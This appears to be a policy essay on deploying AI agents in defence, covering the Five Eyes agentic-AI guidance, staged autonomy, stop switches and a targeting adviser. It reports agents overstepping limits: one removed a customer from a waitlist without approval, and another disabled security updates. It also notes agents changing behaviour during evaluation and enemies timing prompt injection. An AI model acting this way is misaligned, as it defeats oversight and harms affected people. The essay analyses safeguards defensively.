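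A prohibition can be permanent or provisional, depending on the reason for it. A better model might resolve Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare, which concerns reliability, but not its objection to mass surveillance of Americans, which concerns their rights. The security agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants is also provisional, since it too concerns reliability.

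### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the closest thing to an official answer for agents. Cyber-security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote it together and released it on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

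| Risk | What it means | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A procurement agent can reach finances, e-mail and contracts, so an attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | People set the system up unsafely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can keep using an old approval |
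| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connected agents pass on errors and attacks | One agent invents a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to its cause | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs don't show which one went wrong |

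One failure can fall into several categories. In the procurement example, the attacker acts under the agent's own identity, so the logs look legitimate and staff take longer to notice the attack. The excessive access therefore also weakens the monitoring that should have exposed it.

The agencies limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and treat governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". An appendix adds technical conditions, such as passwords or keys that expire when a job is complete, a sealed-off environment, and an incident plan that staff test regularly. The appendix also limits owners to components that they fully understand and whose risks they accept, though few buyers of a commercial language model fully understand it.

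These demands have no legal force, and the main text describes the appendix as a list of prerequisites "to consider". *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Such records would help an organisation defend itself after an incident, but they do not help prevent one unless the safeguards they describe work.

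The agencies leave the hardest judgements to the deployer. They recommend rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't say where low risk ends, how much monitoring is enough or which official must be able to stop an agent. They open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence, but they don't say what an army should do with agents that already exceed the low-risk limit.

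Human oversight is probably the hardest of the four prerequisites to meet at scale. IMDA, Singapore's digital technology regulator, accepts that continuously overseeing every agent workflow becomes impractical for humans. The Five Eyes agencies partly avoid this problem by requiring human approval only for actions that are hard to undo or could do serious harm if wrong, such as deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions those are.

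### The argument for conditions first

The argument that conditions must come first has four premises:

1. Some failures can't be undone.
2. Adversaries will look for failures.
3. Habit and dependence make later correction costly.
4. The evidence on how these systems fail is thin.

It concludes that an organisation should meet its main conditions before a high-stakes use begins.

An incident in Australia illustrates the first premise. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant reserved gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Losing a place on a gym waiting list does little harm, but an agent that removed someone from a list of casualties awaiting evacuation in the same way could kill them. The objection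 is that the harm from delay can be just as irreversible. If soldiers die in a minefield that an unread message would have revealed, nobody can undo their deaths. Irreversible errors therefore count against a tool only to the extent that they are worse than what happens without it.

The premise about adversaries is hard to dispute, since an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that would otherwise be rare. But the NCSC suspects that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, so waiting for a fix could delay deployment indefinitely. That is a good reason to deploy without a perfect filter, but not without limits on access, which an office can set now and which don't depend on what the attacker writes.

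The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal shows how fast dependence can grow. Cameron Stanley expected users of its new agent-building tool to make a handful of agents. They made more than 40,000 in the first week and have made over half a million since, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google, which provides the tool, sponsored that page, and counts of agents on the portal have varied widely. The Pentagon also has a team whose mission is to institutionalise AI there, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. One defence official, quoted by BGR, called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

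Defenders of fast adoption can reply that the Pentagon eventually removed Claude, and that the Department of War's January strategy (2026) requires programme managers to buy systems with replaceable components. Such components make it easier to change a model, but they help much less when an office wants to remove a permission from thousands of agents whose users have come to rely on it in their daily work.

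The evidence is thin. The Five Eyes agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluation methods, and that gaps in these methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". KJZZ reports that in the GAO survey of ten military AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

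The objection to this premise is the most serious of the four. If nobody can reliably validate an agent, requiring validation before use amounts to a ban, and the missing evidence can come only from use. A possible answer comes from the agencies' list. An office can require a named owner, a log, a limited set of recipients and a working stop switch from the first day, because it can check for these without knowing how often the model fails. Measuring the error rate in real work takes longer, and the office may have to start with a very limited use to do it.

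Even if all four premises are true, someone has to compare the harm from starting early with the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose an office needs one month to install its safeguards and can do so before it starts using the tool or during the first month of use. Let b be the benefit of a month's use, q the chance of a grave failure in a month without the safeguards, and L the harm from such a failure. If the safeguards remove nearly all the risk once installed, starting now gains b and causes an average harm of q × L, so waiting is better when q × L is greater than b.

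For a messaging agent, the benefit b might be 100 staff hours. If the agent has a 1% chance of leaking a convoy schedule in that month, and the office considers a leak at least as bad as losing 50,000 staff hours, the expected loss is at least 500 hours and the office should wait. For a policy search tool with the same benefit, the worst error might be a wrongly refused application that takes ten hours to put right. Three such errors would take 30 hours to fix, which is less than the benefit, so the office should start.

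An irreversible failure makes L larger, an adversary makes q larger, and thin evidence means nobody knows q. If users' resistance delays the safeguards from one month to twelve, the expected loss rises to about 12 × q × L, so a risk one-twelfth as large justifies waiting. But the calculation also assumes that the month of waiting produces the safeguards. If the office spends that month on paperwork instead, it loses b without becoming any safer.

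### The case for speed

People who argue for speed believe b is much larger than their critics assume and, in war, includes soldiers' lives. In his January strategy, Hegseth treats military AI as a race and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats obstacles to authorisation, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael believes the department has historically deployed too little AI.

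People who oppose waiting until the conditions are met have a point about incentives. When a tool fails, there is an inquiry, but nobody investigates the harm caused by deploying a good tool a year late. Officials who can be blamed only for failures will probably delay too much.

The strategy cites no evidence that moving too slowly is the greater risk. Capt. Hetrick gave a more concrete example at a conference, where he said that an agent built for the White House's World Cup task force had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reports. Saving that much time can matter a great deal in an emergency, but this figure, like his earlier one for the cyber workflow, comes from the team that built the agent and does not measure accuracy.

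Conditions don't always slow delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. The assessment covers weapons in general, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

One argument against waiting is that a country's caution doesn't bind its rivals. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, who said in October that "bad actors might seek to do harm" with AI whatever policy America adopts, and that its defenders must stay ahead of them. The argument is strongest for network defence, because people working by hand may be too slow against an automated attack. It is weaker as a general reason to hurry, because a rival who rushes an unreliable agent into service also suffers from its failures. To justify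 a particular deployment, an army would need evidence that the rival's tool works and that its own would counter it.

Another worry is that staff who can't get an approved tool will use an unapproved one. Congress evidently takes this seriously, since it asked for a report on unauthorised AI software. MeriTalk quotes Brandon Dixon, of the security company Ent, on a hospitality firm whose personnel staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta AI. This is a single anecdote from a security vendor, and it doesn't show that the staff did so because they were tired of waiting for a better tool. The rush to build agents on GenAI.mil does suggest that demand is strong enough to make the worry plausible. An army can meet most of that demand with an approved chatbot for office work, without rushing a targeting tool into use.

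The best-supported argument for speed is that some faults appear only in use. Few testers would have anticipated the problem with the gym's waiting list. A GAO review of Pentagon testing policies found that those for major programmes largely left out leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting regular feedback from users. However, three months before the gym incident, the Five Eyes agencies had warned of agents that take harmful shortcuts, so a tester who had read their guidance could have looked for one.

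Learning from use also requires someone to count the errors. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the January strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the other measures it names are speed of deployment, cycle time and usage, and a tool can score well on all of these while often being wrong.

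### Raising autonomy in stages

Staged deployment is a compromise in which an agent starts with little freedom and can be given more later. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. Britain's NCSC, in advice reprinted by New Business, likewise advises organisations to start small and plan for failure. The Australian Signals Directorate would let autonomy increase only "as confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Confidence can grow just because nothing has gone wrong yet, so only assurance should justify giving an agent more autonomy.

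The US Army's cyber command is taking a similar approach. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person was still checking all of its agents' work, and that the command would give them more autonomy as they proved themselves. The agents' missions include attacking networks, which is not a low-risk task. Eubank also said that his headquarters decides "daily and weekly" what the agents may do alone. When decisions are that frequent, each step can look too small to question, so someone needs to set the standard for the next stage in advance.

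For a liaison office's messaging agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What must hold before it begins | What triggers a step back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts messages but can't send them | A named owner, inspected access limits, a log and a tested stop switch | An attempt to use a forbidden tool |
| It sends a message after an officer approves it | 300 checked drafts without a serious error | One message with a wrong address or file |
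| It sends routine summaries alone, to four named officers | Three weeks of attacks by skilled testers without a leak | Four serious errors in a sample of 100, or one leak |

The limit of four errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1%, a sample of 100 contains four or more only about 2% of the time, so the office will rarely demote a good agent. If an update raises the rate to 5%, a sample reaches the limit about 74% of the time, and at least one of two samples reaches it about 93% of the time. With a lower limit, the office would catch the change sooner but would also demote good agents more often.

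An office can learn something about honest errors from a clean record in the early stages, but very little about attacks. An enemy who has found wording that works can save it until the agent can send messages, instead of wasting it on one that can only write drafts. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. An office should therefore keep the access limits in force at every stage and not relax them as a reward for good behaviour.

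Deploying in stages works only if someone can reverse a stage. Suppose a captain finds four serious errors in a sample of the agent's work, but three other offices have built automations that depend on its messages. If she revokes its permission to send them, those offices' work stops too. Her commander may also not welcome the decision, because the January strategy has officials rank many AI projects each month by speed and impact. If she needs approval from people who would lose by her decision, the agent will probably keep its permission until something worse happens.

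The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI give her little support. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in a story carried by KJZZ that they are a memo and "not a department instruction". GAO recommended clearer responsibilities for the office that oversees the tenets, and the department agreed but had not acted by 22 October. Written stages could be just as weak, because the strategy's board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes that Congress put such limits in the next defence act, which would prevent the board from waiving them.

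An office can do something about this itself by giving the captain the right to step back first and explain afterwards. Software can cut an agent's permissions automatically when the agent behaves unexpectedly, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. The office can also make each grant of autonomy expire after a month unless someone outside the project renews it, so that the people who want the agent to keep its autonomy have to make the case for it.

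### Three tools

A policy search tool for recruiters may be deployed now. The US Army developed Staff Sgt. Star in less than three months, and its errors usually do little harm and are easy to correct. The office can add missing waivers and fix misleading answers as recruiters report them. From the first day, the tool still needs an approved collection of documents and a link from each answer to the regulation, but neither takes long to set up. Deployment would have to wait if the office wanted the tool to reject applicants without a recruiter, because people wrongly turned away might never complain.

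The conditions that a messaging agent must meet before deployment depend on its permissions. An agent that reads strangers' reports and can also search the whole drive and email any address should never be deployed, because no available test could show that it would withstand a determined enemy, and a narrower agent can do most of the same work. An agent that can message only four named officers may be deployed once the office has inspected its limits and tested the stop switch. An agent that only drafts messages could be deployed sooner, provided it can read nothing except the report it is working on.

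A targeting adviser is a harder case, and the Pentagon will have to face it. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, Christina Dance of the software company Workday credits GenAI.mil's success to its focus on paperwork, with agents kept away from "the pointy end of the spear". Under the January strategy, however, the Agent Network project is meant to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

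With present models, an agent whose output leads to an attack without an independent check should not be deployed, because the enemy can write some of what the agent reads and a strike cannot be undone. A system that only proposes targets may be deployed once its users have shown that it meets demanding conditions. Officers must have the time and original sources to check every proposal, and skilled testers must have tried to mislead the system with planted reports. Officers must also choose better targets with the system than without it, even when some of the reports are false.

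Starting to use such an adviser now and correcting it through use would be a mistake, because its errors may stay hidden even after a strike. The army could instead run the adviser while officers choose targets as they do now, without seeing its list, and compare the two afterwards. That would reveal many omissions without risking lives, though it wouldn't show how officers behave when they can see the list.

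Some tools are already in use, so it is too late to require that they meet conditions before deployment. Knighton says Claude was central to American campaign planning in Iran. Switching off such a tool in the middle of a war could leave a headquarters with too few people who can do the work by hand. It would be safer to limit the model to searching for documents, have officers draw up the target list themselves, and set a date by which the AI adviser must meet its conditions or be withdrawn. Someone would have to enforce that deadline during the war.
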